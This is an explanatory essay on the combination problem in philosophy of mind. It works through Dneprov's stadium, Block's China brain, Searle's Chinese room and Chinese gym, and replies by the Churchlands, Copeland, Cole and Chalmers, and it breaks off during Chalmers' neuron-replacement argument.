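# Can the parts of a conscious system be conscious too? The Chinese gym, neurons and the combination problem

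## The question and the cases that raise it

A human brain consists of billions of neurons, cells that pass electrical and chemical signals to one another. Few people think that any single neuron understands English, and few take this as a reason to doubt that an English speaker does. Now suppose that several thousand people, none of whom knows any Chinese, pass numbers among themselves by fixed rules and together produce a correct Chinese answer to a Chinese question. Most people would say that the crowd does not understand Chinese, and the first reason that comes to mind is that nobody in it does. Applied to the brain, the same reasoning would imply that no person understands anything.

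Philosophers of mind have tried to remove this mismatch either by attributing more understanding or experience to crowds or by looking for something that brains have and crowds lack. The question is when understanding or experience may pass from a whole to its parts, or from parts to a whole. The answer matters for crowds, for the two halves of a brain and for single neurons. Much of the argument goes back to four imagined cases, which are easy to confuse.

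### Four cases

The oldest case comes from *The Game*, a Soviet science fiction story by Anatoly Dneprov (1961). Fourteen hundred young mathematicians sit in rows in a stadium. For about four hours, each takes a binary number from a neighbour, performs a simple operation on it and passes on the result. The narrator, for example, keeps the first four digits and drops the rest. The next day the organiser, Professor Zarubin, tells them that they had acted as the components of a computer and translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian, though none of them knew Portuguese. Only the last word came out as nonsense, because a student had left early.

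Zarubin concludes that machines cannot think. One delegate, Golovin, objects that the delegates had been acting as neurons do, and that nobody ever claimed a single neuron has thoughts, since many neurons produce a thought together. Zarubin replies that in that case the air over the stadium must have been full of thoughts unknown to the people producing them. Golovin sits down, but he gave up too soon, because Zarubin had only restated his proposal in a mocking tone.

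The American philosopher Ned Block (1978) uses a whole country in *The China Brain*, part of his paper *Troubles with Functionalism*. He starts from a table of rules that describes one person's mind. Each line gives the output and next state for one combination of current state and input. Block hands the lines out to the billion citizens of China, whose two-way radios connect them to one another and to an artificial body. Satellites display the current state where everybody can see it. For an hour, perhaps, the country and the body together react to the world just as the person would. Block doubts that there is anything it is like to be this system. His worry is about feelings such as pain, whereas Dneprov's professor asks about thought.

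Lawrence Davis imagined a mind staffed by people before Block did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* also describes a case Davis presented at an MIT colloquium in 1974, in which a system of offices and telephone lines, perhaps inside a giant robot, satisfies a theory of pain. If the theory is right, the robot is really in pain while the staff carry on with their work.

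The most famous case, John Searle's Chinese room, has only one person in it. Searle first published it in 1980 and retold it in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (*Scientific American*, January 1990). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside hand in symbols. He matches them by shape, as the book directs, and hands other symbols back. Unknown to him, the symbols he receives are questions, and the ones he returns are answers as good as a native speaker's. He understands none of it, and Searle argues that no computer could understand Chinese merely by running the same program. The case raises a question about parts and wholes only because of a popular response, the systems reply, which holds that the man does not understand Chinese but is a mere part, like one neuron in a brain, and that the whole room does understand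 it.

In the same article Searle added the Chinese gym. Some of his critics thought the room argument applied only to computers that take one step at a time, and might not apply to neural networks, in which many simple units work at once, somewhat as neurons do. So he imagined a hall full of men who speak only English and who carry out the operations of the units and connections in such a network. Together these men (the players) produce correct answers to Chinese questions. No player knows a word of Chinese and, in Searle's view, the hall as a whole has no way to learn what the words mean either.

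The names are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "The Chinese Gym" as a later name for Block's case, which it retells with telephones instead of radios and with each citizen playing a neuron. The name is better kept for Searle's hall, because the two cases test different things. The gym answers questions in Chinese, while Block's China brain copies the organisation of an entire mind, including its pains, and runs a body. Someone could be sure that the gym understands nothing and still wonder whether the China brain feels pain.

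### Understanding and experience

A being is phenomenally conscious if it has experiences, such as feeling a toothache or seeing red. In the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be that being. Philosophers in this debate usually use "consciousness" without qualification to mean phenomenal consciousness, not being awake or clever. The subject of an experience is whatever has it. Understanding, in the sense that matters for the room and the gym, is grasping what symbols mean.

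A subsystem is a part of a system that does organised work of its own, such as one hemisphere of a brain or a network of neurons within it. A subsystem need not be a subject, and it remains open whether any subsystem of a normal brain is one. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is the state it is because of its causal role, whatever material fills that role. On this view, pain is whatever state is caused by damage to the body and in turn causes wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares mental states to a doorstop, which is a doorstop because of what it does. Functionalists can therefore accept a mind that runs on silicon, but they also have trouble denying that Block's billion citizens together have a mind.

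Whether a system understands and whether it feels anything may be separate questions. Someone could think that the right program would produce understanding without experience, and a robot might have the experience of a dog but understand no language. Searle came to describe the lesson of the Chinese room as one about consciousness, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his original 1980 argument does not directly support this change. Unless understanding requires experience, which is disputed, a proof that the gym understands no Chinese would leave open whether there is something it is like to be the gym.

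The four cases also need care because their working parts are people. The players in the gym are conscious but don't understand Chinese, while a neuron, on the usual view, neither is conscious nor understands Chinese. The gym is therefore a fair model of a brain for questions about understanding, since the parts of both lack the relevant kind, but a poor model for questions about how experience could arise from parts that have none, since the players do have experiences.

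People without philosophical training also seem to treat thought and feeling differently when they talk about groups. Kevin Reuter reviews experiments on this in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*. In 2008, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate how natural various sentences about a company sounded, on a scale from 1 to 7. The statement that Acme Corporation intended to release a new product averaged 6.3, while the statement that it was experiencing great joy averaged 3.7. People also found it natural to say that the company regretted a decision (6.1), but not that it felt regret (2.8). Knobe and Prinz concluded that people attribute intentions to groups but not experiences.

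The numbers make the conclusion look firmer than it is. When Adam Arico varied the sentences more carefully in 2010, the word "feeling" made no difference to the ratings, while mentioning what the company was upset about made a large difference. Other researchers have questioned whether people who ascribe a mental state to a company mean the company itself or only its members. Reuter also notes a replication that found significant differences between cultures. A company is also very different from the China brain, because nobody has arranged its staff to copy the organisation of a mind. The experiments make it plausible that many people hesitate to credit groups with feelings, but they give no reason to think that the hesitation is correct.

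### From parts to wholes and back

Arguments in this dispute rely mainly on two inferences. In the upward inference, we conclude that the whole lacks a property because no part has it. In the downward inference, we conclude that every part has a property because the whole has it. Whether each inference works depends on the property, as a few everyday examples show if we take "parts" to mean pieces of ordinary size rather than protons.

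| Property | Upward: no part has it, so the whole lacks it | Downward: the whole has it, so every part has it |
|---|---|---|
| Being metal all through | Holds: if no part of a spoon is metal all through, the spoon is not | Holds: the handle of an all-metal spoon is metal |
| Containing some metal | Holds: if no part contains metal, the whole contains none | Fails: a pencil has a metal band, but its wood contains none |
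| Weighing over a tonne | Fails: no brick weighs a tonne, but the wall does | Fails: the wall weighs over a tonne, but a brick does not |
| Being able to fly | Fails: no part of an aeroplane can fly alone | Fails: the aeroplane flies, but its seats cannot |

No row can have the downward inference holding and the upward one failing, because if a property always reaches every part of a thing that has it, then a thing whose parts all lack it cannot have it. A weaker downward inference, from the whole to *at least one* of its parts, is the contrapositive of the upward inference, so the two are equivalent.

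If a person understands English, and the brain does the understanding, and no neuron understands anything, then understanding belongs in the same row as flying, and the upward inference fails for it. The same goes for consciousness. This was Golovin's point in the stadium. It does not establish that the gym understands Chinese, because the gym may be like a heap of aeroplane parts, which does not fly either. But it does remove the easiest reason for denying that the gym understands, which is that none of its parts do. Anyone who thinks that the brain understands and the gym does not has to point to some other reason for treating them differently.

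The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who opposed Searle and wrote a companion article to his, suggested that a big enough gym might have mental features that no player has, as brains have features that no neuron has. Searle allows that this is possible but denies that computation could cause it.

One can also keep the upward inference and accept that the brain does not perceive anything. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the German philosopher and mathematician who died in 1716, asked his readers to imagine a thinking machine enlarged until they could walk into it as into a mill. Inside they would find parts pushing on one another and nothing that could explain a perception. He concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance, a thing without parts, and not to any machine or compound, which would rule out the brain. His argument is about explanation, so it is not quite the bare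 upward inference.

### Four verdicts and six positions

Given any whole and its parts, there are four things one can think about which of them are conscious.

- Both the whole and its parts are. The philosopher David Cole imagined in 1984 that each of his own neurons was conscious, and aware of the chemicals washing over it and of its own firing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his point: such neurons would find it implausible that together they produced somebody who understands English, and they would be mistaken.
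- Only the whole is. Most people think this about a person and that person's neurons.
- Only the parts are. This is the natural thing to think about Dneprov's stadium, with its fourteen hundred tired mathematicians and no further mind above them.
- Neither is. A brick wall and its bricks are an example, at least for anybody who does not believe that all matter has experience.

The same four verdicts apply to understanding, and one case can get different verdicts on understanding and experience. Searle holds that neither the gym as a whole nor any player in it understands Chinese. But the players are certainly conscious, so the only possible verdicts on experience are "both" and "only the parts".

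Philosophers and scientists have taken six positions on these choices. Searle holds that the gym understands nothing, because following a program does not amount to understanding, however many people share the work. Defenders of the systems reply, many of them functionalists, answer that a whole can understand when none of its parts does. Block's nation of radio operators is a long-standing problem for the functionalists among them. Other philosophers maintain that conscious beings cannot have conscious parts, which would rule out a conscious nation of conscious citizens. Integrated information theory, a scientific theory that ties consciousness to how far a system works as one unit, has a similar but more exact rule that only the most integrated of any overlapping candidate systems is conscious. Some panpsychists, who believe that the basic constituents of matter have experience, take nearly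 the opposite view and hold that a mind can be built out of smaller minds. They have to answer William James, who could not see how twelve men, each thinking of one word, would add up to a thought of the whole sentence. The sixth position is that single neurons have experience but the brain as a whole does not. Its holders don't have to explain how many cells make one subject, but a neuron has parts too, so they still have to explain how those parts make one.

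## Searle's case that the gym understands nothing

Searle's view that the gym understands nothing comes from a general argument about computer programs that he made ten years earlier. He was arguing against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer running the right program literally understands things, whatever the computer is made of. His example in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man stormed out of a restaurant without paying because his hamburger arrived burnt, such a program could answer that he had not eaten it. Searle didn't object to using these programs as models of the mind, but he denied that they understood the stories.

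In this first version, the man in the room also receives stories and questions in English, a detail that Searle dropped in 1990. People outside the room find his answers equally good in both languages. But he answers the English questions by understanding the words, and the Chinese ones by matching shapes. He has as much of a program for Chinese as anyone could give him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese the way he understands English.

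### Symbols and causes

In 1990 Searle set the argument out as a short proof. Programs consist of rules for handling symbols by their shape, which he calls syntax. Minds have contents, or semantics, in that a thought can be about something, such as an election. Syntax alone neither amounts to semantics nor guarantees it. So running a program is not enough for having a mind. Nearly everyone accepts the first two premises, at least for the sake of argument, and the Chinese room is meant to support the third.

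Searle also has an argument that doesn't depend on what the man in the room knows. Suppose the man decides to read the symbols as moves in a chess game, while a woman looking in through the window reads them as predictions about the stock market. The man handles the symbols the same way throughout, so Searle concludes that nothing in the handling makes them mean one thing rather than another. The argument applies to the whole gym as well as to any player. But it is less decisive than he thinks, because it is far from obvious that a long, sensible conversation in Chinese could also be read as a legal game of chess. A critic can also say that links to the world settle what the symbols mean, for instance if they come from a robot's camera. Searle replied in 1980 that a man inside the robot would not know that the symbols came from a camera, but this reply again depends on what the man knows.

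Searle holds that brains cause minds. He says that certain kinds of thirst come from neurons firing in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, when the peptide angiotensin II triggers them. Anything else that produced thirst, or understanding, would need causal powers at least equal to the brain's, just as an electric engine needs at least as much power as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast. A computer can simulate the hypothalamus down to every synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. In Searle's view, that simulation would not produce thirst, any more than a simulated stomach would digest a pizza.

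Searle allows that silicon, or whatever Martians have in their heads, might think if it has the right causal powers. He objects that strong AI treats the material as irrelevant. Applied to the gym, the objection is that the players copy a pattern of signals, which is not what makes a brain understand. This version of the argument doesn't depend on whether any player knows Chinese.

### From the room to the gym

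Searle added the gym to answer critics who thought that neural networks might escape the room argument. Connectionism, the study of such networks, had attracted many researchers during the 1980s. A network needs no rule book for Chinese. Its designers train it on examples, adjusting the strengths of the connections between its units until each input produces the right output. What it has learned is spread over all these connections, so a man looking up symbols one by one in a book poorly represents how it works.

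Searle had answered a similar challenge in 1980, when some critics asked him to suppose that a program copied every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replied by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in an elaborate system of water pipes, where each connection stands for a synapse in that brain. The right answers come out at the end, but neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and Searle thought it absurd to say that they understand it together. The gym updates this case by replacing the pipes with people.

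Searle also had a second argument against networks, which doesn't need the gym. A serial machine, which takes one step at a time, can compute any function that a parallel machine can. One man could therefore do the work of the whole gym. In each round, he would walk from place to place, work out what each player would have done and write it on a new sheet. He would read the neighbours' states off the old sheet, so the order of his visits wouldn't matter. He would be very slow but give the same answers. Searle argues that if the man doesn't understand Chinese solely by doing these computations, neither does any parallel system that does them.

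The word "solely" makes this argument more careful than it may look. Searle denies only that computation could make a parallel machine understand Chinese, and leaves open that something else about the machine might. But the argument also starts from one man's failure to understand, so any fault in the original step from the man to the room affects this argument too.

### What one player has to know

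Searle did not say how the players would do their work. Copeland (1993), in *The curious case of the Chinese gym*, suggested that they pass one another plastic tokens. Green tokens stand for a connection that helps turn the next unit on, and red tokens for one that helps keep it off. The number of tokens stands for the strength, or weight, of the connection. Each player has a list of whom to give tokens to and how many.

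For example, player A might receive tokens from three neighbours, B, C and D, over connections with weights 1, 2 and 3. When all three are on, they hand over 1, 2 and 3 green tokens, and A's total is 6. If C's connection is inhibitory instead, C hands over two red tokens, and the total becomes 1 + 3 − 2 = 2. If A's threshold (the lowest total at which A turns on) is 3, A turns on in the first case but not in the second.

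Training the gym means changing the lists. Suppose A's final state forms part of the answer, and A should have been on in the second case. The trainer shouts to the neighbours who were on to give A more green tokens and fewer red ones. If each changes by one token, A's total rises to 2 + 4 − 1 = 5, and A turns on.

| | From B | From C | From D | Total | A, with a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
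| All connections excitatory | 1 green | 2 green | 3 green | 6 | turns on |
| C's connection inhibitory | 1 green | 2 red | 3 green | 2 | stays off |
| The same after one correction | 2 green | 1 red | 4 green | 5 | turns on |

To do this job, A has to tell green from red, subtract one number from another, remember the number 3 and follow a list. A doesn't need to know that the tokens have anything to do with Chinese, or with language. When the training improves the gym's answers, A's work stays the same, because the corrections are made to other people's lists.

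A's ignorance therefore follows from how the job is set up. A would be just as ignorant if the gym as a whole understood Chinese perfectly, so A's ignorance is not evidence that the gym doesn't understand it. Searle can still ask where the meaning comes in if each player only counts and more players only add more counting. That is a fair question, but someone could ask the same about a brain. In the simple picture that connectionists use, a neuron also adds up incoming signals and fires if there are enough of them.

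### The Churchlands' answer

In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), Churchland and Churchland's first objection to the gym was the point Golovin made in the stadium: "no neuron in my brain understands English, although my whole brain does."

They also thought the word "gym" was misleading about the scale required. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with more than 10³ connections on average. With one person for each neuron and a child to run along each connection, a fair simulation would need at least 10¹⁴ people, the populations of over 10,000 earths. (At the 1990 population of about 5.3 billion, it would need nearly 19,000 earths.) If someone did build such a system, with all its pathways faithfully modelled on a human brain, they say it would be natural to assume that it could think, though they admit that their theory of how brains work may be wrong.

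The size of the crowd gives us a reason to distrust the feeling that it wouldn't understand anything, because most of us are picturing only a few hundred people in a sports hall, and a few hundred neurons don't understand English either. But its size doesn't show that the crowd would understand anything.

The Churchlands agree with Searle that the Chinese room does not understand Chinese. They think step-by-step symbol machines have the wrong design for a mind, because such machines do badly at things brains do quickly. But they dispute Searle's claim to know that handling symbols could *never* amount to understanding. In their view, that premise already assumes most of the conclusion, and the Chinese room makes the premise tempting but does not establish it.

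The Churchlands illustrate this with an imaginary objection to James Clerk Maxwell, who proposed in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A man waves a magnet up and down in a dark room. If Maxwell is right, this should produce light, but the room stays dark. The critic concludes that electricity and magnetism are not sufficient for light. In fact the magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but the man moves it about 10¹⁵ times too slowly for anyone to see them. They argue that the Chinese room may likewise seem to contain no understanding because we know so little about what understanding is.

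Searle replied that the two cases differ. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects, and physics explains how they make up light. Symbols considered as symbols have no effects except to bring about the next step when the program runs. The physical machine that runs the program does have effects, but if the Churchlands mean that machine, they have given up strong AI, according to which the physical machine doesn't matter.

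This reply leaves out the possibility that the causal structure of a running program could produce meaning. Any machine that runs a given program goes through a sequence of physical states, each causing the next, and this causal pattern is a fact about the machine even though machines made of very different materials can share it. Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, argues that such structure is as real as anything else, and that Searle gives no argument that it could not produce meaning. Searle may be right that it can't, but contrasting abstract symbols with physical causes doesn't prove it.

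### Copeland and the Part-Of principle

Copeland's criticism is narrower than the Churchlands', because he examines only whether Searle's conclusions follow from his premises. He starts with the Chinese room, where Searle argues that because no amount of symbol handling lets the man understand Chinese, no amount of it lets the whole system understand Chinese. Copeland points out that this does not follow, just as we can't infer that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea from the fact that its cleaner never has.

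This objection differs from the systems reply because Copeland does not claim that the room understands Chinese, and his objection would hold even if no computer ever understood anything. He agrees with Searle that the systems reply assumes what it needs to prove, and he thinks that a system running Schank's story program would understand nothing.

Searle replied to the objection that the man is only a part of the system by imagining that he memorises the rule book and all the symbols and does the calculations in his head. Nothing in the system is now outside him. Searle argues that the man still doesn't understand Chinese, so the system can't either, because it is just a part of him. In the original room argument, Searle reasoned from a part that lacks understanding to a whole that lacks it. Here he reasons in the opposite direction, since the man is the whole and the system is the part.

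Copeland grants that the new argument is valid if we add a missing premise, which he calls the Part-Of principle: if X cannot do something, no part of X can do it. But Searle never says why we should believe this, and for many abilities it is false. For example, a piano can't fit through a letterbox, but its keys can. The principle does hold for some properties, such as weight: if a van doesn't weigh over a tonne, none of its parts do. So Searle needs a reason to think that the principle holds for understanding Chinese.

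To show that the principle also fails for mental work, Copeland imagines a man kidnapped by AI researchers, who imprint a program on a small area of his cortex without damaging his brain. The program proves theorems in tense logic, the logic of statements about past and future. The man can't understand the formulas he sees on a screen or prove the theorems, although a part of him can prove them.

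Searle could insist that the man can prove the theorems and doesn't know it. But then the man's denial would not be evidence that he can't, and Searle relies on the same kind of denial when the man who has memorised the rule book says he doesn't understand Chinese. Copeland also sees little promise in saying that the principle holds for understanding and fails only for other things. If any organ, even the liver, were given the ability in question and its output were connected directly to the outside world, that part could do what the person can't.

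I think the restricted principle is harder to dismiss than he allows, because a machine can print correct proofs without understanding them, and Searle would say the same of the patch of cortex.

A liver that emulated a brain would persuade only those who already believe that the right processing is enough for understanding. A better counterexample would use only things that Searle accepts. Suppose surgeons kept a Chinese speaker's living brain in an English speaker's abdomen, fed it from his blood and wired it to its own keyboard. On Searle's account, that brain could understand Chinese while its host did not. Searle might object that the brain is inside the host but not part of him. But he called the memorised system part of the man because everything in the system is in the man.

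Searle had anticipated the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He wrote in 1980 that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. If we say that such a subsystem understands, he argued, we must say that stomachs understand too, since a stomach also processes information under some description. The comparison is weak because a stomach can't hold a conversation. The remark about squiggles describes what the *man* knows about the symbols, but the dispute is over whether something else in him knows more. For this reason, the computer scientist John McCarthy welcomed the memorising version in *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990). He compared the man to a computer running an interpreter, a program that carries out the instructions of another program.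 The view that a whole can understand when none of its parts does has a fuller account of what that second understander might be.

### Two steps from the players to the network

Copeland reconstructs the gym argument in two steps. First, no player understands Chinese, so the gym as a whole does not. Second, the gym simulates a network, so the network does not understand Chinese either.

The first step has the same fault as the argument about the cleaner. Searle might object that he never took that step. He wrote that no one in the gym speaks Chinese *and* that the system as a whole has no way to learn what the words mean, which could be two separate claims. If so, he commits no fallacy, but his claim about the whole system then rests on his general premise about syntax, and the gym example adds no support to it.

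The second step is odder, because Searle spent years warning people not to assume that a simulation shares the properties of what it simulates. He argues that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet, so we shouldn't expect a simulated mind to think. But then we also can't conclude that real storms are dry because simulated ones are. Copeland observes that someone could share Searle's intuition that a hall full of people passing tokens understands nothing and still have no reason to deny understanding to the network they are simulating.

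One way to repair the step is to say that an exact enough simulation of a computation is that computation. Anyone who thinks that understanding consists in computation must then accept that the gym understands if and only if the network it simulates does. But people with pockets full of tokens could not exactly simulate a network with perhaps 10¹⁵ connections. If we stipulate that they can, we are no longer imagining anything like a gym, and Copeland sees no reason to trust our original intuition that the gym understands nothing.

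Searle does not need the second step for his narrower conclusion. If the gym carries out the same computation as the network and understands nothing, then that computation alone does not produce understanding, even if the network has some understanding from another source. He needs only an independent reason to believe that the gym understands nothing.

### Later disputes over the logic

Robert Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, doubts that Copeland's logical point achieves much. He discusses a later variant of the example, in which a clerk has no taxable assets in Japan but his organisation may have some. Damper objects that organisations, unlike the room, are created by company law so that they can own things. This would matter if Copeland were arguing by analogy, but he is showing that a form of argument is invalid, which takes only one case of that form,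 on any subject, with a true premise and a false conclusion. Damper is more convincing when he says that the systems reply need not be so different from Copeland's, since a systems reply that claims only that the whole system *could* understand includes Copeland's point.

Damper also reports that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad considers Searle's memorising version decisive and regards talk of a second system inside the man as ad hoc. That complaint has some force against people who say that the second system must understand, but none against Copeland, who says only that Searle hasn't ruled it out.

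Damper thinks that Searle's thought experiment fails because it leaves out too much. Nobody knows how to write the program, or what it would be like to have memorised it and to run it in one's head, yet Searle claims to know that a man who did this would not understand. Damper recalls learning his multiplication tables by rote and feeling that he understood them better the more he used them. He concedes that a teacher was helping him, whereas Searle's man doesn't know that he is answering questions. The description of the gym also leaves out too much. Readers have to imagine how big it is, how fast it works and what is on the lists, and they may disagree about whether it understands because they have imagined different gyms.

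Shaffer disputes Searle's inference from "the man lacks a Chinese speaker's mental states" to "syntax is not sufficient for mental content". He imagines a world much like ours but with an extra law of nature, under which meaning arises whenever a system of symbols becomes rich enough. Nothing in Searle's story rules out such a law. Shaffer is right that the inference fails, but his imaginary world helps strong AI less than he suggests. If meaning arises there only because of an extra law, the symbols are not enough by themselves, which Searle could say was his point.

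### The argument from causal powers

Searle's argument can be stated without inferring anything about the whole gym from its parts. In this version, he argues that brains understand because of particular biological processes, that the gym copies only the pattern of those processes, and that copying a pattern need not reproduce its effects. Copeland's objections don't apply to this version. In *The Failures of Computationalism*, Searle (1993) still held that a system could run any program without understanding a word of Chinese.

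The strength of Searle's argument from simulation depends on whether understanding is more like digestion or more like control. Damper describes a computer that replaces a car's mechanical engine controls. It senses the state of the engine, simulates the old mechanism internally and adjusts the fuel mixture, so it really does control the engine. Damper credits Copeland with the general point that some simulations duplicate what they simulate and others don't. Searle's examples of storms and stomachs are all of the second kind. He needs a reason to think understanding is too. It isn't enough that brains use peptides to understand, since they also use peptides to do arithmetic, which a pocket calculator does without them.

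The argument also doesn't show that the gym understands nothing. Strong AI is the claim that anything running the right program must understand, and Searle argues that it need not. Even if he is right, a particular thing running the program, such as the gym, might still understand. In 1990 Searle conceded that it is logically possible for a computer to give off consciousness as it gives off heat, though he called the idea scientifically out of the question. To rule out understanding in the gym with any confidence, we would have to know which of the brain's powers understanding requires. Churchland and Churchland note that an artificial mind presumably wouldn't need all of them, such as the power to smell bad when rotting. They think only research can settle which powers are relevant, and Searle doesn't list any.

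In a passage of his 1980 reply to critics that Copeland cites, Searle told the philosopher Daniel Dennett that he found nothing odd in saying that his brain understands English. He compared denying it to saying that he digests pizza but his stomach doesn't. So he cannot dismiss the memorised system because only whole persons understand things. He also cannot deny that the gym understands Chinese merely because its members don't, unless he is ready to say that his neurons understand English. His talk of neurons causing higher-level mental states suggests that he would accept this point.

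The gym is also more awkward than the water pipes for a theory of causal powers, because every player has a living human brain, with all the powers that Searle thinks understanding requires. He has to say that these brains produce an understanding of the English instructions but that nothing in the hall produces an understanding of Chinese, because the players are not connected as neurons are. He may well be right, but passing tokens was supposed to copy the connections between neurons, so he must then explain which features of those connections the tokens leave out and why understanding depends on them.

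## The view that a whole can understand when none of its parts does

Copeland's objection leaves open the possibility that the gym understands Chinese although no player does, but it gives no reason to believe this. Defenders of the gym could most obviously point to its answers, which are as good as a native speaker's. People normally take good answers as a sign that somebody understood the question.

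### The systems reply

Some versions of the systems reply use the room's answers as their only evidence that it understands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the inventor Ray Kurzweil holds that a system that appears able to understand Chinese must understand it. But Searle describes the room as a system that only appears to understand, and Kurzweil's principle contradicts this description but is not an argument against it. Shaffer agrees with Copeland that the usual systems reply begs the question.

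Searle's own treatment of the evidence has a similar fault. He grants that we could reasonably credit a robot with understanding if it behaved exactly like a human, until we learned that it was only running a program. That discovery should change our minds only if running a program can't produce understanding, which is the point in dispute. So the conversation alone won't settle the matter, because each side weighs it according to what it already thinks about programs.

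The philosopher David Chalmers offers a better reason for taking the gym seriously in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room* (1992). He starts from Searle's premise that syntax is not enough for semantics. If this premise means that merely following rules can never produce meaningful thoughts, he thinks brains are a counterexample. A neuron fires or stays silent depending on signals that have no content of their own, and physical laws govern everything it does, yet people can think about elephants. Searle could answer that a neuron merely behaves as the laws describe, whereas a player reads a list and obeys it. But a transistor doesn't read lists either, so this objection would apply to the gym but not to an electronic network doing the same work.

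Chalmers suggests a weaker premise, that shuffling symbols cannot give those same symbols meaning. In the older kind of AI program, a single token stands for elephants. The programmer could have labelled it APPLE and the program would have run the same way, because nothing inside the token relates to elephants. In the networks that the gym simulates, the units follow the rules, but meaning, if there is any, belongs to patterns of activity across many units.

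For example, suppose players 3, 17, 40 and 112 turn on whenever the gym deals with elephants, and players 3, 17, 40 and 90 whenever it deals with rhinoceroses. No player stands for either animal, but the overlap between the patterns reflects what the animals have in common. Swapping the two patterns would spoil the gym's answers, because the trained connections depend on exactly which players are on. A player counting tokens is unaware of these patterns and what they represent.

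The gym is therefore easier to defend than the room, where the man handles the very characters that are supposed to have meanings. We can now say how meaning might belong to the whole and to none of the players, though not yet that it does. A photograph of an elephant has a lot of internal structure that reflects what elephants look like, but it understands nothing. Chalmers himself calls it a mystery how meaning could emerge from lower-level rules, though he adds that brains present the same mystery.

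### A mind distinct from the machine

On the systems reply, the room or the gym understands Chinese, whereas on the virtual mind reply, the running program creates a further subject who does, and who is neither the man nor the room. A video game similarly creates characters who are not the console. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, suggested the virtual mind reply in 1980, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher. David Cole, whose example of conscious neurons appeared earlier, worked it out in detail in the 1990s.

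Cole points out that Searle says very little about the conversation. Schank's programs answered questions about restaurants, but a program that could pass for a person would also have to answer questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not be about the man in the room, and his memories, beliefs and wishes would not affect them, except for his willingness to keep working. So if somebody understands the Chinese questions, that somebody is not the man, and his ignorance of Chinese is irrelevant.

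Cole also argues that this somebody is not the room. Suppose one program answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese answers express one set of memories and deny any knowledge of Korean, while the Korean answers express another set and deny any knowledge of Chinese. If there are two minds here, they cannot both be the room, because then they would be the same mind, and one knows Korean while the other doesn't. Nothing about the room favours one over the other, so it seems that neither is the room.

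Cole's argument has to assume that there are two minds. A novelist can write letters from two characters who don't know each other's languages, but she is still the only person there. The example of video game characters has the same weakness. It shows that one machine can run several personalities, but nobody thinks that a game character really understands what it hears. Cole has a good argument about who would understand Chinese if anyone did, but it leaves open whether anyone does.

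The reply deals better with Searle's man who memorises the rule book. A defender of the systems reply seems forced to say that this man, who is now the whole system, understands Chinese. Cole and Block say instead that the case resembles multiple personality, with an English speaker and a Chinese speaker in one head. McCarthy similarly compares it to an interpreter running another program. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued in 1989 that Searle had done nothing to rule out two such separate minds.

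The table lists the candidates for the one who understands, with some changes that would help to separate them.

| Candidate | In the room | In the gym | What would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker | The man | One player | The answers would change with the worker's own memories and beliefs |
| A subsystem | The memorised program inside the man | A group of players who do the language work | The answers would stay the same if we removed everything outside the subsystem |
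| The whole system | The man, the book and the papers | All the players with their lists and tokens | The same candidate would remain if we swapped the program for another |
| A further subject | The person whom the answers describe | The same | A new program would bring a new subject, while new workers would make no difference |
| Nobody | – | – | The answers would never be anyone's, whatever we changed |

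If the man goes home at noon and a woman takes over, using the same book and papers, the answers go on mentioning the same breakfast. If the man stays and somebody replaces the book and papers, the answers may suddenly seem to come from a taller person with a different past. These cases are strong evidence against the worker being the one who understands. They also make it natural to speak of a subject other than the worker, since the apparent speaker depends on the program. But both cases concern only the content of the answers, so they can't rule out the last row.

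The physicist Roger Penrose finds it hard to believe that there is a further subject. He imagines the room enlarged to the size of India, with Indians doing the processing, and thinks it very implausible that their work would produce a disembodied understanding without affecting their own consciousness. But Cole's conscious neurons would be in the same position, since they know nothing of the person they make up. If Penrose thinks people differ from neurons in this respect, he has to explain why.

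### Replacing neurons one at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) avoids the charge of begging the question by starting from a system everyone agrees is conscious. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red.) He defends the principle of organisational invariance, that any two systems with the same functional organisation, described finely enough, have the same kind of experience. A description of functional organisation covers a system's parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the present states of the others and on outside inputs, but not what the parts are made of.

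In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers applies the argument to the Chinese room. He treats the room as a case about experience because Searle believes that understanding requires experience. He imagines a Chinese speaker looking at a red apple. Surgeons remove one of her neurons and put a tiny agent in its place. The agent notes the signals that arrive, works out what the neuron would have done and stimulates the neighbouring neurons accordingly. The surgeons replace the rest one by one, until her skull contains billions of agents and no neurons. If the skull is too small, the agents can sit outside it and communicate by radio.

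At this stage the system is a gym, though one built to the exact plan of a brain and connected to a body. Next, one agent takes over from two neighbours and keeps a slip of paper for the state of each neuron she now stands in for. The mergers continue until a single agent moves among billions of slips, updating each one from its neighbours, and the system is the Chinese room or close to it. The woman's body has behaved the same way throughout, because every change preserved the organisation that controls it.

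Suppose the room at the end has no experience. The woman at the beginning had experience, so it must have disappeared at some point in between.

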